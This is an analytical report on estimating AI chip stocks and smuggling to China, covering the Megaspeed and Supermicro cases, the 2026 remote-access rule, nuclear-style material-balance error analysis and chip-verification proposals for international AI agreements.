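Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI's median draws on research that found detection rates of about 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. Epoch argues that detecting smuggling is easier than intercepting it, because investigators who catch a repeat offender also learn about earlier shipments. That is a sensible reason to expect the detection rate to be higher than the share of shipments that officers seize, but it doesn't establish how much higher. A note in Epoch's report gives the range as 10% to 60%, and using that range would raise the bottom row of the table to about 253,000.

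The estimate also depends on when large cases become public. Prosecutors announced the Supermicro charges in March 2026, a month before Epoch AI published. Without that case, the same three steps give 268,000 H100e, less than half the estimate. An analyst working in February would have had no way of knowing that they should assume a much lower detection rate.

Epoch AI considers it almost certain that the true total is above 300,000 H100e. This seems slightly overconfident, since its own 90% interval starts below that figure and only about half of the alleged total remains after the first two steps. But more cases have emerged since then. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges against a Chinese national over 917 servers, which would hold about 7,300 chips at eight per server.

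### An estimate from sellers in China

The second estimate counts sellers instead of missing chips:

> Chips smuggled per year = number of vendors × chips per vendor ÷ share of smuggled chips that vendors handle

For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 vendors, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The geometric means of these ranges are about 75 vendors and 1,570 chips, which multiply to about 118,000 chips. Some buyers arrange their own imports, so Epoch assumes vendors handle about 82% of the chips. That raises the total to about 144,000.

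The estimate multiplies two uncertain numbers, so it ranges from fewer than 8,000 chips if both are low to 1.8 million if both are high, although both extremes are unlikely.

The vendor counts come from journalists. In mid-2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported more than 70 distributors and contacted 25 of them, while the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops and spoke to 11. One vendor said orders were typically 200 to 300 chips, and another described a single order of 2,000.

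The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces. Server listings that gave quantities averaged about 1,200 chips and card listings about 400, which implied a total of around 100,000 H100s advertised in December 2024. CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Two sellers could advertise the same chips, or a seller could advertise chips it hoped to obtain later.

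Epoch AI had less reporting on the number of vendors in 2025, so it widened the range to 20 to 200. It also allowed for much larger sellers from April to July, when the United States was blocking sales of Nvidia's H20. The *Financial Times* reported that over $1 billion of restricted chips reached China in those months, and that one seller handled almost $400 million. This method gives a median of about 700,000 H100e for all smuggling through 2025, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

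Epoch AI combined the two methods by averaging random draws from each, with more weight on the missing-chip cases. Even so, the combined median of 660,000 is closer to the result from vendors. Averaging raises the median when both distributions have a long upper tail. For example, if two methods each give 300,000, 600,000 or 1.2 million with equal probability, each has a median of 600,000, but the median of their nine possible averages is 750,000.

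Averaging the two methods also narrows the interval, because a low draw from one often offsets a high draw from the other. This narrowing is justified only if the methods' errors are independent, and here they overlap. Five of the twelve cases contain evidence about both missing chips and resale, and some of the chips that the *Financial Times* saw on sale may have come from the Supermicro scheme. The lower bound of 290,000, which is higher than either method gives alone, therefore deserves less confidence than the label "90%" suggests.

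### Estimates from CNAS and ChinaTalk

Two earlier estimates cover parts of the same period. CNAS made one for 2024, which CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) summarises as between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips. ChinaTalk extended it to 2025. Epoch AI converted both to the same units for comparison, with 90% intervals in brackets:

| Period | Earlier estimate (H100e) | Epoch's estimate (H100e) |
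|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000), from CNAS | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000), from ChinaTalk | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
| Total | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

Epoch AI's total is 47% higher than CNAS's in H100e but 23% higher in number of chips (466,000 against 378,000). The rest of the difference comes from which chip models each assumes were smuggled. For 2024, Epoch assumes that 83% of the smuggled chips were Hoppers, while CNAS assumes about 67%, with more of the older A100s. For 2025, Epoch assumes that about half were Blackwells, because the *Financial Times* described the B200 as the most widely available restricted chip and both large cases involve it.

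The three estimates roughly agree, but they aren't independent because they share most of their inputs. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took its number of vendors and sales per vendor largely from CNAS. All three rely on the same few newspaper investigations. If the journalists missed a large group of sellers, or believed sellers who were boasting, all three estimates would be wrong in the same direction.

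SemiAnalysis's figure is higher, with more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips having reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary published on 5 December. At the wattages used earlier for OpenAI, 1.5 GW would power about 1.0 million H100e if every chip were an H100, or 1.8 million if every chip were a GB200. The total may include chips that arrived in 2026, so it doesn't necessarily contradict Epoch's median for the end of 2025.

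### Megaspeed: imports against an inventory

Megaspeed rents computing capacity to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. It was founded in 2023, so its opening stock was zero and its chip balance is unusually simple:

| | GPUs |
|---|---|
| Imports, 2023 to November 2025 | At least 136,000 |
| GPUs that Nvidia catalogued at Megaspeed's sites | About 86,000 |
| Residual | At least 50,000 |

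The missing chips make up 37% of the imports. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of them are B200s, so the 50,000 chips equal 111,000 H100 equivalents (H100e).

Some of the missing chips could have been in a warehouse, at a site that Nvidia didn't visit, or with a lawful new owner. Nvidia's figure may also be less exact than a count of individual chips, because it was for servers and racks "equivalent to" some 86,000 GPUs. Late deliveries are a less likely explanation, because Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, although another supplier could have kept delivering. Epoch's assumption that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 went to China fairly reflects the evidence.

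The US government has had much better access than the public. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and in May 2025 asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, according to a government statement quoted in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). A month later, American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed in person. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation, but neither department has published a count of the chips.

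On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, so they need a licence to receive American technology and will normally be refused one. The department cited a "significant risk" of diversion but didn't say that any took place, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). Singapore is still investigating whether Megaspeed broke its laws, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

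Megaspeed says it operates lawfully and complies with US export controls. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reported that the company has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs. If the law firm matched each chip to an invoice and published the result, the census could settle whether the residual is real. But Megaspeed is paying for the work, so outsiders would want to see the underlying list.

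### Supermicro: how much of $2.5 billion reached China

In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people linked to Supermicro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of servers to China. According to the indictment, the servers went first to a buyer in Southeast Asia, which prosecutors call Company-1. Epoch AI believes Company-1 and Megaspeed are different companies, so the chips in the two cases shouldn't overlap.

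The indictment expressly says that $510 million of servers reached China in April and May 2025, and also that most of the servers Company-1 ordered for the defendants went there. Different readings therefore give very different numbers of chips. The table assumes the same mix of chips for every reading, half of them B200s.

| Reading | Value of servers | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Only the shipments expressly described | $510 million | 29,000 |
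| Half of the servers | $1.25 billion | 71,000 |
| All of the servers | $2.5 billion | 141,000 |

Epoch AI uses the range from half to all. The choice also affects the estimate of all smuggling based on missing chips, which multiplies the number of detected chips to allow for undetected ones. Moving from the first row to the last adds 112,000 H100e to this case and, assuming 80% accuracy and a 25% detection rate, about 360,000 to that estimate.

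Supermicro really did sell the servers, so its revenue wouldn't have revealed the diversion. An analyst who compared Company-1's purchases with the electrical capacity of its data centres might have seen that the chips were probably somewhere else. Epoch AI estimates that the servers held about 80,000 chips, which would need roughly 140 MW if half were B200s and the rest Hoppers. The indictment alleges that Company-1 didn't have the capacity to store or use what it was buying.

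One defendant, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, has pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). The co-founder, Wally Liaw, denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Sun's plea is strong evidence that diversion took place, but it doesn't settle whether the amount was closer to $510 million or $2.5 billion.

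### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

The 86,000 GPUs that Nvidia found at Megaspeed's sites may have given Chinese companies more computing capacity than the 50,000 it didn't find. Chinese customers could use the 86,000 over the internet without anyone moving a chip or falsifying a record.

Until November 2026, renting export-controlled chips abroad through the cloud was generally legal. BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A company that couldn't buy an H100 for a data centre in Shanghai could therefore rent one in Malaysia if it wasn't under sanctions and didn't plan a prohibited use.

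Rental is a bigger problem for a supply check than smuggling, because correcting the shipment records wouldn't solve it. As with OpenAI, a developer may use far more chips than the records link to it. If a perfect record of chips in China linked a developer to only 40,000 H100e, the developer could still rent another 60,000 and truthfully declare 100,000.

Epoch's smuggling estimate leaves out chips that China rents. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts these at between 670,000 and 9 million H100e, starting from the 16 million H100e that American cloud providers own and allowing for what American AI labs rent. The upper figure is nearly half of the world's AI computing capacity, so it is useful only as a ceiling, but even the lower figure is slightly above the median estimate for smuggling. The post's main conclusion is that nobody outside the cloud companies knows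 the true number.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

On 19 November 2026, the Commerce Department changed its rules to require a licence for supplying advanced AI chips when the supplier knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing capacity to a company headquartered in China, or whose ultimate parent is. The rule applies worldwide, and also covers customers headquartered in Macau and other places under a US arms embargo. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions.

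Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 that is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, so the threshold is about 758 H100s. The threshold applies to single sites and to the combined capacity of linked data centres.

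A threshold of 758 H100s is low compared with the amounts that matter for a national balance. Even the lower estimate of 670,000 H100e equals almost 900 rentals of that size. The rule should therefore cover the large clusters that developers use to train leading models, although smaller rentals will remain uncounted.

The rule also applies when a data centre changes how it uses chips it already has. Data centres that were already providing significant capacity to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, or they may lose access to future exports. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the government's claims about the legality of earlier rentals are open to challenge.

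The most useful part of the rule for checking declared compute is the information it requires from companies. Overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies must now identify their end users, according to ABC News. ChinaTalk had argued that the US government couldn't know how much capacity China was using without such a requirement. The records would let officials add rented chips to a Chinese developer's total, but outsiders may not see those records. BIS gave no estimate of current rentals when it announced the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026).

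SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. At $1.95 per H100e-hour, that amount would rent about 736,000 H100e for one year or 184,000 for four. SemiAnalysis also expects that Chinese labs may move training back to China while still running finished models on chips abroad. If they do, a balance of the chips in China would become a better guide to their training capacity, but it would still miss much of the capacity they use to serve customers.

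## Error margins and the smallest undeclared stock that would show

A chip balance almost never matches a declaration exactly, so an analyst has to decide how large a gap would suggest undeclared chips. The threshold depends on how wrong the supply estimate could be and on whether its errors cancel out or add up.

### Random and systematic error

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with this problem for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries haven't diverted uranium or plutonium from civilian plants, and its 2022 glossary distinguishes two kinds of measurement error. Random error varies in both directions between measurements, so its average shrinks towards zero as inspectors repeat the measurement. Systematic error stays the same throughout a series of measurements, so repetition doesn't reduce it.

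Suppose an analyst estimates chip sales for 12 quarters, each with equal sales and an error of 10%. If the errors are random and independent, the error in the total is 10% ÷ √12, or about 2.9%. If they all come from using the same wrong price, the error in the total is still 10%.

Every input to a chip balance carries some of both:

| Input | Random part | Systematic part |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | Discounts that vary between orders | A price set too high for a whole chip generation |
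| Yields | Good and bad batches of wafers | One assumed yield, applied for years |
| Lags | Delays at individual sites | An average delay that is too short |
| Owner shares | Errors for different companies that partly offset | Reliance on one analyst's figure for a company |
| Retirements | Failures of individual chips | Leaving retirements out altogether |

Systematic errors matter more, because analysts usually choose one value or range and apply it widely. A single mistake can also push different figures in opposite directions. Epoch AI counts most owners' chips when the vendor records the sale, which overstates what they have installed. It counts xAI's chips mainly when a data centre comes online, which usually understates what xAI owns, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

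Inspectors can estimate a systematic error by measuring a standard, a sample whose true value they already know. For chips, the closest equivalent is a vendor's own total, such as the shipments Nvidia announced in late 2025. But Nvidia's total can't serve as an independent standard for Epoch AI's estimates, because Epoch AI has already used Nvidia's disclosures to adjust its model. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI found that its code was using higher Nvidia prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended. Correcting the prices pushed its estimate of H100 and H200 sales above the number Nvidia had apparently disclosed, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, and the total barely changed.

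### Adding up the errors

The standard error is the typical size of an estimate's error. If errors follow the usual bell curve, a 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors to each side of the estimate. To find the standard error of a total, an analyst squares the standard errors of its independent parts, adds them and takes the square root:

> Standard error of total = √(error₁² + error₂² + error₃²)

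If the estimates for the parts are all wrong in the same direction for the same reason, their errors add. The example below divides a world stock of 20 million H100e into three parts. The Nvidia figure is based on Epoch AI's estimate that the company had sold over 13 million H100e by the end of 2025, and the 7% error is the gap between Epoch AI's model and Nvidia's own total. The other two percentages are guesses.

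| | Stock (million H100e) | Standard error | Standard error (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 13.0 | 7% | 0.91 |
| Google's TPUs | 3.8 | 15% | 0.57 |
| Everything else | 3.2 | 20% | 0.64 |
| Total, independent errors | 20.0 | 6.3% | 1.25 |
| Total, errors in the same direction | 20.0 | 10.6% | 2.12 |

Nvidia has the smallest percentage error but contributes the most to the total error. If the errors are independent, halving the error for "everything else" would lower the total only from 6.3% to 5.6%.

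Shared errors matter less when an analyst compares two companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* says that its intervals for different owners reflect the same uncertainty about Nvidia's total sales. If Nvidia sold 5% more chips than estimated, both companies would have more, and their order would stay the same. Two companies' intervals can therefore overlap even when there is little doubt about which has more Nvidia chips.

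### Estimates that share a source

When two estimates agree, it is tempting to trust both of them more. How much more depends on the correlation between their errors, *r*, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical:

> Standard error of the average = standard error of each × √((1 + r) ÷ 2)

Averaging two estimates that each have a 10% error gives an error of 7.1% if their errors are uncorrelated (*r* = 0), but 9.7% if *r* is 0.9. Averaging ten estimates with an *r* of 0.9 between each pair still leaves an error of 9.5%.

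Public figures on AI chips are often closely related. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, its estimates of who owns the chips and its model of wafers and memory both start from its estimates of chip sales. For China, Epoch AI's report on smuggling implies a stock of about 1.2 million H100e from legal imports and domestic production at the end of 2025. Epoch AI also put Chinese companies' share of the world's stock at just over 5%, or a little over 1 million H100e. A *New York Times* article quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly* gave 1.16 million, but the newspaper said it relied on groups including Epoch AI, so all three figures probably come from the same estimate.

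Two ChinaTalk writers separately estimated the computing capacity available to China, including chips rented abroad. One counted chips, while the other worked back from what Chinese companies needed to train and run their models. Both arrived at roughly 2.8 million H100e before comparing notes. Their agreement is better evidence because they worked separately, but it is still partly luck, since the chip count has a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The writer who counted chips wrote that he would be shocked if the figure were accurate to much better than an order of magnitude.

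Comparing estimates that share a source can catch bookkeeping mistakes, such as one Epoch AI corrected in April 2026. It calculates the chips held by "Other" owners by subtracting the named owners' chips from the total. Because of stale data, it hadn't properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips, so they counted towards both Oracle and "Other". According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), this had inflated the world total by around 1 million H100e, or 5%. The correction brought the ownership figures back in line with the sales figures they came from. If the sales figures had been 5% too high, comparing the two sets would not have revealed it, because the ownership figures would have contained the same error.

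Error margins don't allow for mistakes like this. The IAEA glossary specifically excludes slips such as transcription errors from its estimates of measurement error. Epoch AI's simulations likewise vary uncertain prices and shares, but they can't account for a subtraction that nobody knows is missing. If every owner had honestly declared its chips in March 2026, an analyst using the ownership total would have wrongly concluded that a million H100e were missing from the declarations.

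### Material unaccounted for

The nuclear equivalent of the residual is *material unaccounted for*, or MUF. Inspectors calculate it for one plant, or part of one, between two stocktakings:

> MUF = (opening inventory + increases − decreases) − closing inventory

The part in brackets is the stock that should be present according to the books, and the closing inventory is the stock the operator finds. For items that staff can count, such as fuel assemblies, the IAEA says MUF should be zero, and any other result points to a problem. For powders, liquids and gases, some difference is normal because scales and samples are imperfect and material sticks to pipes.

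AI chips are countable items, so someone with a complete list of them should have zero unaccounted for. Outsiders don't have that list, so they estimate chip numbers from revenue and prices. Their estimates have a margin of error, just as a plant's measurements of powder do.

For such a plant, inspectors combine all the measurement errors into a standard error for MUF and compare MUF with it. They have to choose how large a result will count as an alarm. A false alarm occurs when measurement error alone pushes the result past that level, and a missed loss occurs when material really is missing but the result stays below it. Raising the alarm level reduces false alarms but increases missed losses.

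An alarm level of 1.645 standard errors gives a 5% chance of a false alarm. To be 95% sure of catching a loss, the loss has to be another 1.645 standard errors above that level:

> Smallest loss that would reliably show = 3.29 × standard error

The IAEA usually wants few false alarms, because each one has to be investigated. Its 2001 glossary gives a false alarm rate of 5% or less, and the 2022 edition gives 1% as an example. The 2001 edition also sets a "high" probability of detection at 90% and a "low" one at 20%.

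The 2022 glossary lists the errors that experience has shown to be achievable at different plants, from 0.2% for uranium enrichment and 1% for plutonium reprocessing to 25% for waste stores. Even a 1% error can hide the loss of enough plutonium for a bomb, which the IAEA puts at roughly 8 kilograms. At a hypothetical plant that processes 800 kilograms a year, a 1% error is 8 kilograms, and the smallest loss that would reliably show is about 26 kilograms, enough for three bombs.

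Someone who knows the size of the error can also exploit it. In what the IAEA calls "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for), an operator removes material without falsifying anything and relies on measurement error to hide the loss. According to the IAEA's glossary, the chance of catching this is low at plants with very large inventories. Operators can also use unverified discards to bring MUF to whatever value they want. A chip owner could do the same by falsely claiming to have scrapped old hardware. An unverified 1% retirement rate worldwide would be enough to hide about 200,000 H100e.

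### The same test for the world's chips

Applying this test to chips requires some invented numbers. Assume the world stock was 22 million H100e at the end of 2025, which is what Epoch AI's figures imply if its 660,000 smuggled H100e were exactly 3% of the total. Using 20 million instead would make all the results 9% lower. Assume also that every owner makes a declaration, that honest declarations contain no errors, and that the supply estimate has a standard error of 5%, which the previous example suggests is slightly optimistic.

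1. The standard error is 5% of 22 million, or 1.1 million H100e.
2. The alarm level is 1.645 × 1.1 million, or about 1.8 million.
3. The smallest gap that would reliably show is 3.29 × 1.1 million, or about 3.6 million.

That gap is twice OpenAI's entire estimated fleet. The result depends directly on the standard error:

| Standard error | In H100e | Smallest gap that would reliably show |
|---|---|---|
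| 5% | 1.1 million | 3.6 million |
| 1%, as in plutonium reprocessing | 220,000 | 720,000 |
| 0.2%, as in uranium enrichment | 44,000 | 145,000 |

Changing the alarm level helps less. The next table assumes a 5% standard error and a developer hiding 1.74 million H100e, as many as OpenAI was using.

| Chance of a false alarm | Alarm level | Chance of catching the developer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.9 million | 77% |
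| 5% | 1.8 million | 47% |
| 1% | 2.6 million | 23% |

An analyst who accepts a 20% false alarm rate would probably catch the undeclared stock. But a false alarm would mean publicly accusing someone of hiding more than a million chips, and few governments would act on a test that was wrong so often. Mistakes such as the Oracle error also raise the false alarm rate. If the supply figure were 1 million H100e too high and nobody noticed, the rate would rise from 5% to 23%.

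These gaps are also large compared with what a developer needs to train a leading model. Epoch AI wrote in September 2026 that a lab with 1 million H100e could do dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at the same time. If "dozens" means at least 24, each run needs no more than about 42,000 H100e. A hidden stock of 3.6 million H100e could then support more than 80 of these runs at once, and even 145,000 could support three.

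Developers now train much larger models than GPT-4, which dates from 2023, so the 300,000 H100e at xAI's Colossus 1 are a better benchmark for 2026. Running at 40% of their peak speed for 90 days, they could perform about 1.8 × 10^27 operations, 18 times the threshold in California's frontier AI law. If the estimate of world supply had a 5% error, the test would flag a hidden cluster of that size only about 9% of the time, barely more often than it would raise a false alarm. With a 0.2% error, it would almost certainly detect the cluster.

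Waiting a year doesn't help if the percentage error stays the same. If the stock grows 2.5-fold in 2026, the smallest gap that would show grows from 3.6 million to about 9 million H100e. Repeating the test every quarter wouldn't help much either, since most of the error is systematic and would be there each time.

### A balance for China

China is the best case for a national test because its government declares a total and researchers have estimated each source of its chips. The ranges below for legal imports and domestic output come from ChinaTalk, which relied heavily on Epoch AI's data. The smuggling range comes from Epoch AI.

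| End of 2025 | H100e | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Domestic output | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Total supply | 2.02 million | 1.5 to 3.0 million |
| Declared by the state | 1.61 million | |
| Residual | 0.42 million | −0.1 to 1.4 million |

The declared figure is the industry ministry's 1,590 exaflops, taken to mean 16-bit operations. The range for total supply was calculated by assuming the three errors are independent and combining them with the square-root formula, separately for the low and high sides. This method is only approximate for such lopsided ranges. Adding the low ends together and the high ends together would give a wider range of 1.2 to 3.3 million.

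The supply estimate exceeds China's declaration by 420,000 H100e, or about a fifth of the estimate, but the range for this residual includes zero. Several ordinary choices would also change the result. For example, using ChinaTalk's own estimate of smuggling, 452,000 H100e, cuts the residual in half. That estimate is also unstable, since news of the Supermicro case alone raised ChinaTalk's median for chips smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

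Installation delays matter just as much, because the ministry presumably counts only working data centres, while the supply estimate includes all delivered chips. The figures quoted by Chip Briefing imply that Chinese companies' total compute more than doubled each year in 2024 and 2025. At that rate, a three-month delay would lower the installed supply to about 1.67 million H100e and nearly eliminate the residual. A six-month delay would lower it to 1.37 million H100e, and China would appear to have overstated its capacity by about 240,000 H100e.

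An analyst could therefore choose a delay that made the figures match, then report that China's declaration was accurate. That would be no better than a plant operator adjusting its discard figures until MUF came to zero.

The supply figure and the ministry's figure also count some chips differently. For chips that don't support 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI divides the chip's 16-bit speed by the H100's 8-bit speed. Such a chip counts for half as much in H100e as it does when an analyst converts the ministry's 16-bit exaflops. If Chinese data centres have many of these chips, the supply figure is too low for this comparison.

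The residual therefore doesn't help determine whether China has overstated or understated its stock. The balance does support interpreting the ministry's exaflops as 16-bit, because an 8-bit interpretation gives a stock of 0.8 million H100e, well below the bottom of the supply range.

The balance also shows how much a country could hide. The smallest undeclared stock that would reliably show is 3.29 standard errors, the full width of a 90% interval. For China, that is about 1.5 million H100e, nearly as large as the stock the government declared.

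### Counting sites instead of sales

An analyst can also count chips from the bottom up, by listing data centres and estimating what each one contains. This count is usually too low because it leaves out every site that nobody has found, whereas a count based on sales is supposed to include every chip and can be too high or too low.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which listed about 500 systems from company announcements and other public sources, shows how much this can miss. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimates that its dataset covered 10% to 20% of the world's capacity in March 2025. Coverage was also very uneven:

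| Group | Share in the dataset |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H100s | 20% to 37% |
| AMD MI300Xs | About 18% |
| Google TPUs | Less than 4% |
| Nvidia chips designed for China | About 2% |
| Meta's chips | 43% |
| Apple's chips | 0% |

Companies that sell or rent chips like to advertise large installations, while those that build chips for themselves have less reason to. Coverage has since improved, but by September 2026 Epoch AI's data centre database still covered only 44% of the world's AI compute.

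These percentages also depend on sales estimates. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* calculated its coverage by dividing the number of chips it had found by outside estimates of how many existed. The range for H100s is so wide mainly because those estimates ran from 2.5 to 4.5 million chips. The count by site therefore can't confirm the sales total, because that total is needed to work out how complete the count is.

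The two methods agree better on each country's share of capacity. The supercomputer dataset put 75% in the United States and 15% in China, compared with 72% and about 10% in the customs-based estimate. Because public announcements and Taiwanese export records are different kinds of evidence, this agreement is some evidence that the shares are roughly right. But the estimates are for different dates, and the dataset's shares are accurate only if the 80% to 90% of capacity it misses was spread across countries in the same way as the capacity it covers.

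Matching a single site with its owner's purchases is hard because the share of the owner's chips installed there is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100e of Nvidia chips in the first nine months of 2025, and that its Abilene data centre had about 250,000 H100e by September. Epoch considers it plausible that half of Oracle's chips went there. But a quarter or nine-tenths wouldn't be absurd either, and those shares would put Oracle's purchases between 280,000 and 1 million H100e.

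Site counts work much better for xAI, which keeps nearly all of its own chips at two locations. According to Epoch AI, it also reportedly owns or uses smaller data centres in Portland and Georgia. One in Atlanta reportedly has about 12,000 GPUs, few compared with the 550,000 H100e at the two main sites. If xAI had claimed to own 2 million H100e at the end of 2025, an analyst could have rejected the claim with some confidence. However, site counts could miss a large secret site.

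### World, country and company

The levels can be compared using the same rule, that the smallest gap that would show is as wide as the 90% interval. The world interval is calculated from the assumed 5% error, while the others come from the estimates themselves.

| End of 2025 | Estimate (H100e) | 90% interval | Smallest gap | Gap as share of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 22 million | 20.2 to 23.8 million | 3.6 million | 16% |
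| China | 2.0 million | 1.5 to 3.0 million | 1.5 million | 73% |
| Google's installed chips | 3.4 million | 2.6 to 4.6 million | 2.0 million | 59% |
| OpenAI, from spending | 1.64 million | 1.14 to 2.41 million | 1.3 million | 77% |

The check is currently useful only at the world level. Even there, it mainly detects declarations that overstate compute, because chips missing from the declarations could belong to unlisted owners.

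For a country like China, the check can detect a declared total that is wrong by a factor of about two, but not one that is off by 20%.

The check is weaker still for most companies. Epoch AI derived its estimate for CoreWeave from the power capacity CoreWeave itself had declared, so the narrow interval of 758,000 to 805,000 H100e does not mean that a gap of 47,000 would be visible. If CoreWeave had understated its power by 20%, the estimate would have fallen too, and the interval would have looked just as narrow.

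## What fuller records would allow, and the case for and against relying on them

Much of the error in a chip balance comes from converting dollars, watts and wafers into chips. The companies that make, sell and run the chips keep records of individual items, so an auditor with those records could count chips one by one, without these conversions.

### Records that companies keep private

| Record | Who holds it | What it would improve |
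|---|---|---|
| Wafer and packaging logs | TSMC, SMIC, Amkor | Production |
| Memory shipments | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Production, as a cross-check |
| Serial numbers and sales lists | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Huawei | Production and unsold inventory |
| Server shipments | Foxconn, Quanta, Dell, Supermicro | Imports, exports and ownership |
| Hardware inventories | Cloud companies and other owners | Closing stock and chips installed |
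| Warranty and repair records | Vendors and server makers | Retirements |
| Rental contracts | Cloud companies | Chips used by each developer |

Serial numbers would help most. Manufacturers often burn one into each chip, where an inspector can read it physically or through software, as Shavit notes in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). A vendor's list of serial numbers would remove the need for price assumptions. It would also prevent double counting, because a chip keeps the same number from the packaging plant to the data centre.

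Warranty records are weaker evidence. They show which chips failed and where, but owners have no reason to file a claim when they scrap a working chip because it costs too much to run. Buyers of smuggled chips have no reason to file one either.

Suppose packaging logs list 1 million chips of a new model. The vendor has 40,000 in its warehouse, server makers hold 30,000, and owners' inventories contain 915,000. That leaves 15,000 unaccounted for, or 1.5% of production, which is too few to detect with an estimate based on revenue. But the auditor has their serial numbers and can ask the last company recorded as holding them what it did with them.

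An owner could also list chips that it has secretly sold. Inspectors can catch this by picking serial numbers at random and asking to see the chips:

> Chance of finding at least one missing chip = 1 − (1 − share missing)^(number of chips checked)

If 1% of the listed chips are missing, about 230 random checks give a 90% chance of finding one, whether the owner lists 100,000 chips or 10 million. Larger gaps take far fewer checks. At Megaspeed, 37% of the imported GPUs were missing from Nvidia's count. With a list of the imported serial numbers, five random checks would have had a 90% chance of finding a missing chip, but they might not have shown where it had gone.

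Sampling tests only the chips an owner has listed. An auditor can discover unlisted chips only from someone else's records, so the method depends on complete production logs.

### What inspectors would count under the main proposals

Shavit designed a system for checking rules on large training runs. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips for traces of past work, so they would need a directory of who owns every chip. An international consortium would monitor the factories and follow each wafer, die and finished chip until it reached its final owner. The last holder would be responsible for anything that disappeared on the way. Owners would then report resales and damage, although individuals who bought a few chips could be exempt.

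Shavit estimates that in a world with 10 million chips, inspectors would need to check about 232,000 a year to have a 90% chance of catching a training run of 10^25 operations within a month of its end. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The estimate assumes that chips keep reliable logs of their activity, which would require new software and secure hardware.

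Counting chips is a smaller part of the plan in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper by researchers at RAND and elsewhere. The paper divides verification into four tasks. Inspectors would check that declared computing work happened as described, that it followed the rules, that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that nobody had hidden chips. A chip count helps only with the last task, for which inspectors would verify the location and owner of randomly chosen chips from manufacture to destruction.

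Baker and colleagues treat financial audits and information from data-centre suppliers as supplementary evidence, partly because a cheat could forge documents. By that standard, a balance like Epoch AI's, which is built from company accounts, could support a verification system but not replace inspections.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, proposes the strictest count. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans. Governments would have 120 days to register every group of chips with more than 16 H100e of capacity, an amount that cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would list each group's location, chip types, quantities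 and, where available, serial numbers, and governments would update it at least every 90 days.

Governments would also have to give 14 days' notice of any planned chip transfer and get approval for it from an international technical body. Broken chips would count as working until that body certified that they had been destroyed, so owners could not hide chips by claiming to have scrapped them. Monitoring of new chips would begin at the factories that make processors and high-bandwidth memory and continue through packaging and server assembly.

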